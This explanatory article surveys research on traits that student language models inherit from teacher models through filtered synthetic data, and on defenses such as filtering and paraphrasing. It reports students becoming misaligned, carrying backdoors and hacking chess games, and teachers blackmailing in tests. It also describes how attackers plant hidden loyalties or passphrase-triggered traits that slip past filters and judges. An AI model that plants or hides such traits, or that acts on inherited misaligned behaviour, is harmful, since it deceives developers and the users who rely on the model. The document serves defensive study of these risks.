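# Defenses against traits inherited from teacher models in synthetic training data

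## What can a student model inherit from the model that wrote its training data?

Many language models learn partly from text that other language models wrote. The model that writes the text is the teacher, the model that trains on it is the student, and the practice is called distillation. Developers distill because it is a cheap way to give a small model much of a large one's skill. They don't have to pay people to write tens of thousands of answers.

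Besides the skill the developer wants, a student can acquire traits, which are dispositions the task never called for, such as a favorite animal, a political sympathy or a willingness to cheat. Since 2025, several research groups have shown that traits can pass from teacher to student even after a filter has removed every training example that mentions them. Proposed defenses include cleaning the data, picking another teacher, changing how the student trains and auditing the student afterward. Whether any of them works depends on how the trait passes to the student, which can happen in more than one way.

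### How developers make and use synthetic data

An instruction dataset is a list of prompts with a response to each. Alpaca, a widely used one from Stanford, has about 52,000 pairs. Its prompts are mundane requests, such as explaining what an API is, converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, or listing three things people forget when planning a party. To make a synthetic dataset, a developer collects prompts like these, sends them to a teacher model, saves the responses and removes those that are malformed, wrong or objectionable. The teacher may work under a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, which can be left out of the student's training data. One dataset can have several teachers. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the training responses for Olmo 3, an open model, came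 from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1.

The student usually starts from a base model, a network that has already trained on a huge body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues the training on the prompt-response pairs. The student reads a prompt $x$ and predicts the teacher's response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training procedure adjusts the student's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

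$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token that the teacher wrote at position $t$. The loss falls as the student gives more probability to the teacher's tokens. It has no term for what the text means. If the teacher has a habit of preferring one of two equally good words, or one of two equally arbitrary digits, matching that habit lowers the loss just as matching the substance of the answer does.

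A developer with access to the teacher's internals can train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, instead of training it only on the token the teacher sampled. This gives the student far more information per example, including information about traits. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in *Beyond Owls*. They taught a teacher an arbitrary numerical function, had it write word lists and answers to ordinary instructions, and removed all digits and task-related words from the text. When a student was trained on the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, its predictions explained 38% of the variance in the function's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear fit. The predictions of a student trained on the sampled text explained none of the variance, though it did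 learn to answer with four integers. Published datasets usually contain only sampled text, so the sampled-text result is the relevant one for most of their users.

Developers also choose how much of the student to change. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

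Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $r$, the rank, is the number of directions in which the correction can change the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while at rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together have about 65,000. Many people use LoRA because it saves memory in this way, but it also affects inheritance.

### The owl experiment

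*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported the experiment on which most later work builds. The researchers gave one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models a system prompt declaring a love of owls and asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A filter removed every completion that contained anything other than numbers in a strict format, so the training data contained no words. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining lists and asked this student model fifty variants of a question about its favorite animal.

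The experiment has two controls, the original model before any fine-tuning and a student trained on numbers from the same model without the owl prompt. The second matters more, because fine-tuning on numbers could by itself change how a model talks about animals. According to Nature's press release for the journal version, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students whose teacher had a favorite animal or tree named that favorite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had none. The effect appeared with other animals and with trees, and also when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step reasoning for math problems instead of numbers.

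The more worrying experiments replaced the owl-loving teacher with a misaligned one, which gives harmful or malicious answers its developers would not want. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it broadly misaligned. Cloud and colleagues used such a model to write reasoning for math problems, and kept only traces that reached the correct answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The students still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Number sequences also passed on misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911 (*Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Scientific American).

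Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suggested in Scientific American that the filters may have missed something. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers cannot tell which ones go with a trait better than chance. The team had also tried language-model classifiers, shown models labeled examples, and read many samples by hand, all without reliably finding the trait. Hickok's explanation is not very plausible for the numbers, because a three-digit number has almost no room for meaning and the effect largely disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, which a readable hint would not explain. It is more plausible for the reasoning traces, since a judge that passes each trace as harmless could still miss a slight drift in tone across thousands of them.

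In the discussion under their post, Cloud and colleagues said that they could not get wealth-seeking behavior to transfer, and that a student of an owl-loving teacher may come to like other birds as well. A reader who had repeated the owl experiment reported there that the student also named the owl as its *least* favorite animal slightly more often, about 1% of the time compared with almost never. Part of what transfers may be a tendency to produce the word "owl" rather than a preference for owls.

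Transfer also depended heavily on the training method. Cloud and colleagues used LoRA at rank 8 for their open-weight students, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that transfer was strongest at middling ranks and vanished under full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) traced the middling peak to the use of one learning rate for every rank. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred most. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 sequences, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired a strong preference. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) also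 reported transfer without LoRA, from a teacher steered by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. The claim that subliminal learning is a LoRA artifact therefore looks wrong, although full fine-tuning on a modest dataset often seems to transfer little of the trait.

Dubiński and colleagues have since shown that students can inherit traits more complex than a favorite animal, at least in part. They trained a teacher to count letters in strings of words and had it answer unrelated Alpaca instructions. A student trained on those answers improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in a version where both models trained only their attention layers. A control student trained on the original model's answers stayed at 26.6%. In another test, the teacher had a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in the presence of a trigger. It replied in French whenever a prompt contained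 a female name. The student trained on number sequences with no names or French, and afterward replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. A student trained on numbers from a teacher steered to cheat at chess tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes, against 10.9% for the model before fine-tuning. The letter-counting students trained only on text, but the French and chess students in these comparisons trained on the teacher's probabilities, so their figures overstate what a text-only dataset would do under the same conditions.

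### Three routes from teacher to student

The most obvious way for a student to inherit a trait is through the visible content of its training data. For example, a teacher biased toward the United Kingdom praises British institutions in its answers, and the student learns to do the same. Content filtering can in principle stop this, because a reader can see the trait in each offending example.

Subtle semantic cues are harder to filter out. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-12B answer the Alpaca prompts as concisely as possible under a system prompt that favored the United Kingdom. They removed every response that matched any of about a hundred patterns, such as "Parliament" or "sterling", and then every response in which a language-model judge detected even slight positive sentiment. Most of the remaining responses look like ordinary terse answers. But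 a stricter judge later picked out a reply to the prompt about forgotten party tasks, "Ice. Bin liners. Extension cords.", where an American would have written "trash bags". One such reply isn't evidence of bias, and a filter that deleted every faintly British word would also delete a good deal of harmless English. But thousands of such replies lean the same way, and their effects add up when the student trains on them.

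How much of the transfer these cues explain is disputed. Draganov, Dur and colleagues argued in a follow-up post, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, that leftover references could not explain all of it, because the trait still came through after the strict judge removed anything remotely suspicious. They also found that datasets made by steering the teacher, some of them quite overt, transferred the trait less well than the prompt-based ones. However, Feng and colleagues cite later analyses in which judges and human readers often could identify the hidden preference from the data. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each response into a vector that represents its meaning, subtracted the vectors of clean reference responses, and compared the remainder with a list of candidate topics. On a scale where 0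 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified the topic of the bias with a score of 0.83 when they knew which model had been the teacher and 0.46 when they did not. The trait also passed to students from other model families, which share a language with the teacher but not its weights. Given these findings, meaning seems the likelier carrier. The strict judge could still have missed the signal, since it rated samples one at a time and the signal may exist only in the aggregate.

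Statistical patterns specific to a base model are the strangest of the three, and the owl numbers are the standard example. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) gives the clearest account of how meaningless data can transmit a preference. The owl prompt shifts the teacher's internal activations in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher mention owls more often, an effect that would look similar in any model. It also has effects specific to this network, such as slightly changing the probabilities of certain digits. The filter removes the mentions of owls but leaves the digits. A student with the same network can then fit those digits by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also produces a preference for owls. A student with a different network would have to fit the digits some other way, so it would not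 acquire the preference.

The experiments support this account fairly well for simple preferences. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher while it was writing the data, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Resetting the trained student along its own learned direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. Preferences for some animals could not be steered in the original model, and those did not transfer either. The account fits skills less well. The best single vector that Dubiński and colleagues found raised the letter-counting score to only 48.8%, below that of their best student.

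This kind of pattern may also occur in ordinary sentences. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had teacher models that favored a particular animal paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects, and kept only paraphrases that a judge scored as almost perfectly faithful. The student's preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than that of a student trained on neutral paraphrases. The increase was 18.1 points even when every sentence disparaged dolphins. The effect was similar but smaller for eagles, and preference for the other three animals changed by less than four points. Because the teacher and student were the same model, the result doesn't show whether the preference was passed on through patterns specific to that base model or through traces of meaning in the paraphrases, but either would be about equally hard to filter out.

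A single dataset can carry a trait by all three routes at once, and closing one leaves the others open. The defenses aim at different ones:

| Defense | What the developer does | Route it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Deletes examples that show the trait | Visible content |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the responses | Subtle cues in wording, and patterns specific to the teacher's base model |
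| Different base model for the student | Breaks the match between the two networks | Base-model patterns only |
| Regeneration | Keeps the prompts and has a trusted model write new responses | All three, if the trusted model lacks the trait |
| Mixing teachers | Reduces the share of data from any one teacher | All three, by dilution |
| Changes to the student's training | Limits or redirects what the student learns from the same data | All three, chiefly the two that filters miss |
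| Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards | Scores the student's own answers automatically in place of copying a teacher's | All three |
| Checking the teacher | Rejects a teacher before it writes anything | All three, at the source |
| Comparing students | Looks for the trait after training | None; it detects what came through |
| Documentation | Records which model wrote what | None; it lets later users pick a different base model or trace a problem |

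Intuition is most likely to be wrong about the cases in the middle of the table. Using a student from another model family is a sensible defense in the owl numbers case, but it doesn't help in the bin liners case.

### Accidents and attacks

Most inheritance is presumably accidental. A developer chooses a teacher because it is good at mathematics or writes clear prose, and the teacher also has some disposition that the developer didn't consider. In a real pipeline, Google DeepMind traced a tendency to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and a persistent failure to accept the current date, largely to the teacher's responses. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) studies inherited negative emotion, blackmail and censorship in open models. When inheritance is accidental, nobody has hidden the trait, so the teacher will often show it when tested for it, and traces of it may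 remain visible in the data.

A deliberate attacker tries to remove those advantages. Draganov and colleagues designed their dataset as such an attack, with secret loyalties in mind, where a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or government. The attacker picks the trait, writes the system prompt, and can run the defender's own filter over the data before publishing it. The attacker can also tie the trait to a passphrase, so that ordinary testing of the finished student doesn't reveal it. Such attacks have limits. In their experiments, success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than the number, so 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Open-ended prompts also carried the sentiment much better than questions with one right answer. *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that a misaligned teacher combined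 with a bias prompt moved students' scores across four categories of bias by 21.55 points on average, while neither alone moved them by as much as 5. Creative writing carried the bias better than code did, and compatible model families mattered as well. An attacker who controls the teacher and knows which models people like to fine-tune could meet all of these conditions.

Anyone who builds an open dataset has to worry about traits passed on both by accident and through deliberate attacks. The builder typically takes responses from teachers whose own training is undisclosed, so the data may carry traits nobody intended to include. The builder may also accept contributions from strangers, who could plant traits on purpose. A defense that works against one risk may fail against the other. For example, checking a teacher for known unwanted traits is reasonable protection against an accident,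 but it doesn't help when a contributor names one teacher and uses another.

The builder also has no say over the student, because other people will choose the base model and fine-tuning method and mix in data from elsewhere. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at coding tasks, all of which carried an instruction to pass the grading script at any cost. Its rate of misaligned answers stayed near the untrained model's 7%, so a builder who tested this data alone would have judged it harmless. When they added clean examples with an ordinary instruction, until the cheating examples made up only a fifth of the mixture, the rate under the cheating instruction rose to 16%.

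## How is a defense against inherited traits tested?

To measure how much of a trait a defense removes, researchers need to know what the trait is and how much of it the student would have acquired without the defense. They usually know neither when the trait is inherited by accident, so nearly every test uses a planted trait, one that researchers give the teacher on purpose. These tests follow the design of the owl experiment and add one step.

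### The standard experiment

The settings below come from *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026), a replication of the original experiment on small open models. Step 4 is an addition to the experiment.

1. The researchers plant a trait, such as a love of pandas, with a system prompt.
2. The teacher continues 30,000 short lists of numbers.
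3. After filtering, the researchers keep 10,000 of the completions.
4. The researchers apply the defense, which may alter the data or the way the student trains on it.
5. They train one student with the defense and an otherwise identical one without it, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
6. They ask both students about their favorite animal, and put the same questions to the untrained model and to a clean control, a student trained in the same way on data from a teacher without the trait.

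The clean control measures shifts caused by the fine-tuning itself, which can be large. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on math solutions from a teacher with no planted preference, and the student's probability of naming the dog as its favorite animal fell from 19.9% to 11.0%. Someone who compared a defended student only with the untrained model might credit the defense with such a drop. During this neutral training, probabilities tended to change the most for animals a model already favored.

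A defense can also appear to work because it stops the student from learning anything, so a useful test also measures the intended skill. Yanagisawa and colleagues used accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. If the defense involves a second model, for instance to reword the data, that model may have preferences of its own. Applying the defense to the clean control's data would reveal them.

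### Residual transmission

Residual transmission is the share of the trait's transfer that remains after the defense. If $d$, $u$ and $c$ are the rates at which the defended student, the undefended student and the clean control show the trait, then

$$R = \frac{d-c}{u-c}.$$

Suppose the clean control names the panda 5% of the time, the undefended student 45% and the defended student 13%. Then $R = (13-5)/(45-5) = 20\%$, and the defense has removed four fifths of the transfer. Now suppose the undefended student reaches only 7% and the defended student 6%. The formula gives 50%, but the entire effect is two percentage points, which could easily be noise. If the three rates have independent standard errors $\sigma_d$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_c$, the standard error of the ratio is roughly

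$$\frac{\sqrt{\sigma_d^2 + R^2\sigma_u^2 + (1-R)^2\sigma_c^2}}{|u-c|}.$$

With standard errors of three points on each rate, the first result is 20%, give or take about 10 points. The second is 50%, give or take more than 180 points, which is too imprecise to be informative. The actual standard errors may be larger than three points. When Dubiński and colleagues ran their French backdoor experiment three times, the students' rates were 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%.

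A related ratio has the same problem in König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They steered teachers to refuse fewer harmful requests, trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless ones, and divided the student's change in compliance by the teacher's. At the weakest steering, the Qwen2.5-7B teacher complied with 5 of 100 harmful requests instead of 4, and its student complied with 7, compared with 6 for the control. The resulting ratio of 1.00 nominally means complete transfer, but König and colleagues rightly call it unreliable because each model complied with only one more request.

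Yanagisawa and colleagues published measurements for each animal in enough detail to compute residual transmission. Their defense penalizes the student for drifting from its original model, most heavily early in training.

| Case | Clean control | Undefended | Defended | Residual transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, strong effect | 5% | 45% | 13% | 20% |
| Invented, weak effect | 5% | 7% | 6% | 50%, but meaningless |
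| Gemma-3-4B, wolf, math solutions | 2.7% | 56.6% | 23.2% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wolf, number lists | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% | Undefined |
| Qwen2.5-3B, dog, number lists | 20.4% | 6.4% | 17.8% | 18%, but the trait moved backward |

In the last row, data from a dog-loving teacher made the student much less likely to name the dog. The defense kept the student close to the control, but there was no inherited love of dogs to block. If ratios were averaged over many animals, those with the smallest denominators would dominate, so it is safer to average the rates first, divide once, and publish the rates next to the ratio.

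### Measuring the trait

Most studies test for the trait by asking the student about it directly. Feng and colleagues asked each student 50 questions about its favorite animal, requested one-word answers, sampled 20 answers per question and counted those that named the teacher's animal. Many students answered "Qwen", the name of the model, but brought up their teacher's animal when asked about something else. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B gave a valid one-word answer about 99% of the time before fine-tuning and as a clean control, but only about 50% of the time after training on data from animal-loving teachers. A low rate of naming the teacher's animal may therefore mean only that the student has stopped answering the question.

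Counting mentions of the trait in answers to unrelated prompts avoids this problem. Feng and colleagues asked students to describe a perfect weekend or tell a short story, then searched the replies for the animal. But cats appear in stories for many reasons, and a trait such as loyalty to a particular government may never come up in one.

A third measure needs no sampling. The researcher gives the student the beginning of an answer, such as "My favorite animal is the", and measures the probability that the animal's name comes next. This picks up shifts too small to change what the student writes, so a higher probability doesn't guarantee a change in behavior. The result also depends on the wording. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured the probability that an answer *begins* with the animal's name, which largely misses the preference in a student that has learned to reply in full sentences.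 Some traits can't be measured by the probability of a single word, so they tested whether students had picked up a habit of writing in French by running a language classifier over answers to 100 English questions.

The result of a test also depends on when the researcher measures the trait. Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked students throughout training and found that traits often rose sharply and then receded, so they reported averages over checkpoints, the saved versions of the model. Dubiński and colleagues saw a similar drop when they repeated their backdoor experiment with a student trained on 4.5 million sampled number lists instead of on the teacher's probabilities. The share of prompts with female names that the student answered in French peaked at 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later, when training ended. A single measurement also can't show whether a defense prevented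 a trait or only delayed it.

### Off-target transfer and lucky traits

A student may inherit something close to the teacher's trait instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured this by scoring each student on 30 traits of the same kind, such as 30 colors. For a teacher with trait $z$ and a possible answer $z'$, they computed

$$\mathrm{SL}(z,z') = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{p_{\text{after}}(z' \mid q)}{p_{\text{before}}(z' \mid q)}\right],$$

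the average gain in the log-probability of $z'$ over ten questions $q$ such as "What's your favorite color?" The result is a 30-by-30 matrix, and ordinary tests look only at its diagonal, where $z'=z$. They repeated this in 30 conditions, which covered five models and data as varied as numbers, chemical symbols, math solutions and Python code. Teacher and student always started from the same model.

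In 678 of the 900 cases (75.3%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 cases, a trait from the same group gained more, as when a teacher that loved emerald produced a student that moved further toward green. The teacher's trait still came first about 25% of the time, compared with the roughly 3% expected by chance among 30 candidates. The gains are measured relative to the untrained model, so they include drift unrelated to the teacher. Early in training, for example, students of 29 of the 30 color teachers moved away from blue, the model's usual answer, and most other colors gained. But the grouping held in all 30 conditions after Zhao and Zhong subtracted each row's and column's average.

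Testing a defense only against the teacher's exact trait can miss much of what the student inherited. After training on numbers from a teacher that loved vermilion, the student's log-probability gain over a control was 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and 0.16 for vermilion. A researcher who asked only about vermilion would have concluded that there was almost nothing to defend against. Related behavior can also shift. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen students of teachers with a favorite politician refused fewer questions about politicians than the clean control, which refused 20–25% of them.

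The choice of traits to test can also mislead researchers. In the same replication, Qwen students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the clean control did. But a preference for Donald Trump appeared in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% in the control. Another model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no transfer of any trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer for six tree and color preferences taken together, though pine and maple were each not significant in at least one setting. LoRA rank and dataset size can also determine whether any transfer appears.

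It makes sense to test defenses on traits that transfer well, since the others leave nothing to block. But choosing those traits from the same runs used to compute the ratio inflates $u$, because some of them will have transferred strongly by luck, and this makes the defense look better than it is. Choosing traits on one set of random seeds and computing residual transmission on another avoids this.

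A stricter approach is to test a whole batch of traits. The researchers fix the list in advance and drop a trait only if the teacher itself fails to show it. They then train one student per trait and score every student on every trait. The scores form a confusion matrix, in which $y_{ij}$ is the gain of student $i$ on trait $j$ over the untrained model, and the researchers fit

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[i=j] + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

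Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ adjusts for a student that scores high on everything, $b_j$ adjusts for a trait that rises regardless of the teacher, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. After these adjustments, $\gamma$ is the extra gain on the trait of the student's own teacher. When the matrix is complete, $\gamma$ equals the average on the diagonal minus the average off it. If a batch gives a $\gamma$ of 15 points without a defense and 3 points with one, the residual transmission is 20%.

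Ten traits require 100 evaluations, although researchers can skip some of the off-diagonal ones. The traits should be fairly different from each other. If a batch contained both red and vermilion, transfer from one to the other would lower $\gamma$ and look like an absence of transfer. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a similar principle in a setting where the student picks up the trait from a judge's scores rather than a teacher's text. It applies one recipe to 48 combinations of student, data type, pair of traits and method of giving the judge its trait.

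### From animal preferences to misalignment

Tests often use animal preferences because they are harmless and easy to plant and count. Misalignment is harmful and harder to plant and measure. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to plant it but could not get it to transfer reliably, so they have no result on whether their defense works against it. Dubiński and colleagues were interested in forms of misalignment such as secret loyalties, but judged them too difficult to elicit and measure, so they used skills, backdoors and cheating at chess as stand-ins. In the main experiments, the teacher and student started from the same model.

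The most demanding of these was the arbitrary numerical function, which came from a small neural network with random weights, so no model could have been trained on it before. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it. The transfer data consisted of 250,000 continued word lists and 10,000 answers to ordinary instructions. Three students were trained, each for a different random network. The best explained 38% of the variance. The other two explained 21% and 25%, below the 27% and 26% that a simple linear fit achieved, respectively. So the evidence that a student can inherit a wholly new skill, beyond the format of the answers, is weak.

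Letter counting is a better test case for defenses. The student and its control both trained on ordinary text, with the same 11,000 prompts, seed and settings, so their datasets differed only in which model had written the responses. The gap between the two students was 17.5 points, large enough to reliably measure what fraction of it remains after a defense is applied. No system prompt the researchers tried raised the untrained model above 29.8%, which suggests that the student had acquired more than a tendency that a prompt could bring out.

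A test built for preferences can miss a backdoor completely. The students replied in French to 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had never trained on, and to none without a female name. A researcher who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing, and finding a trait that nobody knows to look for takes a different kind of audit. The result also depended on which layers were trained. When both models trained all their layers instead of only the attention layers, at the same LoRA rank, the rate never exceeded 1%.

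In their chess experiment, Dubiński and colleagues had to rule out that training on numbers, or steering the teacher in any direction, was enough to damage a student's alignment. They trained students on numbers from an unsteered teacher and from teachers steered in random directions. Each of these students tried to hack in at most 7.3% of games, while the three students of the cheating teacher did so in 50.0%, 62.5% and 62.5%.

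These results suggest that a defense that blocks a preference for owls may not block misalignment. A preference can often pass to the student as a shift in a single direction, and a defense might block that shift but let through a skill or a conditional behavior that requires more than one direction. Failure on owls is more informative than success, because a defense that can't stop such a simple trait is unlikely to stop a more complicated one transmitted the same way.

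The planted trait must also be strong enough to pass to the student when no defense is used. In the refusal experiment of König and colleagues, a Llama-2 teacher that complied with 45% of harmful requests produced a student that complied with 5%, close to the control's 2%. When steering raised the teacher's rate to 94%, the student's rose to 25%. A defense tested with the milder teacher would therefore have seemed to work even if it did nothing. Qwen2.5 showed no such threshold. A teacher that complied with 59% of requests produced a student that complied with 25%, compared with 6% for the control. The students trained on full sentences, so subtle cues in the wording may have contributed to the effect.

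## Can filtering or paraphrasing clean the data?

Cleaning a dataset before training, if it works, protects every student later trained on it, regardless of base model or training method. The builder can delete suspicious examples or have another model reword them. Deletion has worked poorly in tests. Rewording has worked better, though still far from well, and it can introduce an unwanted trait if the model doing the rewording has one.

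### How the cleaning methods work

The simplest filter is a keyword list. A builder worried about favoritism toward the United Kingdom writes patterns such as "British" and "Parliament", and a program deletes every response that matches one. This takes almost no compute and never misses a listed word, but the builder has to know the trait in advance and think of every way it could appear.

Word-frequency comparison finds the suspicious words automatically. A program counts how often each word $w$ occurs in the suspect dataset and in a reference dataset, computes the ratio

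$$r(w) = \frac{n_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{\max(n_{\text{reference}}(w),\,1)},$$

and flags examples that contain words with unusually high ratios. The result depends heavily on the reference. If the suspect dataset contains terse answers and the reference contains chatty ones, the highest ratios will mostly reflect the difference in style.

A language-model judge rates how strongly each example shows a trait, and the builder deletes examples that score above a threshold. The judge can catch implications that keyword filters would miss. It can also look for general problems when the trait is unknown, though it does better with a description of what to look for.

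Outlier detection needs no description. An embedding model converts each prompt and response into a vector $e_i$ that represents its meaning, and an algorithm looks for vectors that don't fit in with the rest. The method called spectral signatures subtracts the average vector $\bar e$, finds the direction $v$ along which the vectors vary most, and gives each example the score

$$s_i = \big((e_i - \bar e)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

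The builder then deletes the highest-scoring examples. SPECTRE does much the same, but first rescales the data using estimates of the average and spread that a few extreme points can't distort. Activation clustering sorts the vectors into groups and discards a group that looks suspicious. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random, on the theory that a few splits are enough to separate an unusual point from the others. All four methods assume that the bad examples differ from a clean majority.

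A builder with samples of bad data can train a classifier on them. This is an unusually strong position for a defender, because someone must have already found the hidden trait to label samples of it.

To paraphrase the data, the builder keeps every example and asks another model to reword each response without changing its content. The student then trains on the reworded responses. The builder doesn't have to know which examples carry the trait, or even what the trait is.

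### A test of eleven defenses

Draganov and colleagues ran the broadest test of these methods. They had a teacher model that favored Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom write short, ordinary-looking answers to prompts from the full Alpaca set of 52,000. They cleaned each dataset, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini on what remained, and asked these students 50 variants of "Name your favourite" religion, leader or place. A narrow score counts answers that name the target, and a broad score also counts closely related answers, such as Christianity for Catholicism. Students trained on clean data, with no planted preference, scored near zero.

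The eleven defenses are an ordinary and an informed word-frequency filter, an ordinary and an informed judge, paraphrasing, four outlier detectors, a classifier, and a control that deletes a random tenth of the data. The ordinary word-frequency filter used standard Alpaca answers as its reference, while the informed one used answers the same teacher had written without the bias. The ordinary judge, GPT-5.1-mini, read 1,000 examples, listed themes that seemed suspicious and deleted any data that matched them. The informed judge was told the target, the teacher and the method of the attack, and was shown examples of what to look for, which is more information than any real defender would have.

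Draganov and colleagues first checked that the filters work on older attacks. Both ordinary filters caught every example in a dataset that plants a backdoor with the nonsense word "BadMagick". The informed judge caught every example in two datasets that change a model's behavior through seemingly harmless material, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes. The informed word-frequency filter caught all of the Hitler examples but none of the examples about dishes. A stronger judge, given the codebook, separated 1,035 multiple-choice examples that carried a hidden code from 1,035 ordinary ones without a mistake.

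No filter in this main comparison caught more than 6% of the examples with planted preferences. The informed judge did best, flagging 5.8% for the United Kingdom and 1.4% for Catholicism, and the examples it flagged had some connection to the target. The word-frequency filters flagged between 4.1% and 5.4%, often because of irrelevant details such as code block formatting. The ordinary judge flagged at most 1.2% of the planted examples, compared with 7.8% of a clean dataset, so its flags were not evidence that an example came from a biased teacher.

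The narrow scores in the table are averages over the four targets. The last column gives the residual transmission for the two students pooled, treating random deletion as the undefended case and the clean control's rate as zero.

| Treatment of the data | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini | Residual transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 57% | 60% | 100% |
| Word frequency, ordinary | 56% | 63% | 102% |
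| Word frequency, informed | 60% | 61% | 104% |
| Judge, ordinary | 59% | 54% | 97% |
| Judge, informed | 52% | 50% | 88% |
| Paraphrasing | 39% | 33% | 61% |

The word-frequency filters and the ordinary judge had no measurable effect, and the informed judge had very little. Paraphrasing by GPT-5.1-mini removed about two fifths of the transfer. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the rate at which the student named Reagan from 78% to 24%, Catholicism from 66% to 32% and Stalin from 59% to 22%. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from their strongest defenses marginal. That is fair for some of the GPT-4.1 results, such as the fall from 80% to 60% for Reagan, but it understates the reductions in GPT-4.1 Mini. Still, a student that names Reagan a quarter of the time is clearly biased, since a clean one almost never does.

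The United Kingdom was an exception. GPT-4.1 Mini named it more often after paraphrasing, 52% of the time instead of 36%. This was probably noise, because with 50 answers per score, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. By comparison, the 54-point fall for Reagan is more than six standard errors. Including the variation between training runs would make the 16-point rise even less remarkable. The same student's broad score fell from 52% to 40%, and the broad scores also fell in all seven other comparisons. Since the broad score accepts every answer that the narrow score accepts, a narrow score of 52% and a broad score of 40% can't come from the same set of answers. The gap gives some idea of how much the scores vary between samplings. The paraphraser may instead have added some British flavor, and running the clean dataset through it would settle that.

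Draganov and colleagues tested the other five defenses only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Its average score was between 50% and 63% with the outlier detectors, compared with 60% with random deletion. The classifier did as well as paraphrasing on average, but its results were very uneven. The score for Stalin fell from 59% to zero, while the score for the United Kingdom stayed at 36%. The classifier was a small Gemma model trained on 2,000 examples from each of the four planted datasets and 2,000 clean ones. It identified the right source only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The researchers deleted every example that it didn't label as clean. If its guesses were spread evenly over the five labels, this would delete about four fifths of any dataset, clean or not, so some of its success may have come from giving the student less training data.

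The outlier detectors also had no real chance in this test, because every example came from the biased teacher and there was no clean majority for the planted examples to stand out from. This is a fair test of what happens when a builder uses a single teacher and inherits a trait by accident, since the whole dataset comes from the biased source in that case too. But it provides little evidence about how well outlier detection would work if a contributor added a few thousand planted examples to a large clean dataset. It is also unclear what a perfect filter should have done here, since removing every planted example would have deleted the entire dataset.

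Filtering may also change what the student inherits without weakening it much. In an earlier post, *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025), Draganov and colleagues compared students trained on keyword-filtered data with students whose data a judge had also filtered. With the judge added, mentions of Catholicism dropped considerably, but the students came to prefer Eastern Orthodoxy. Students trained on the Stalin data often came to love Lenin, and some trained on the UK data preferred Ireland.

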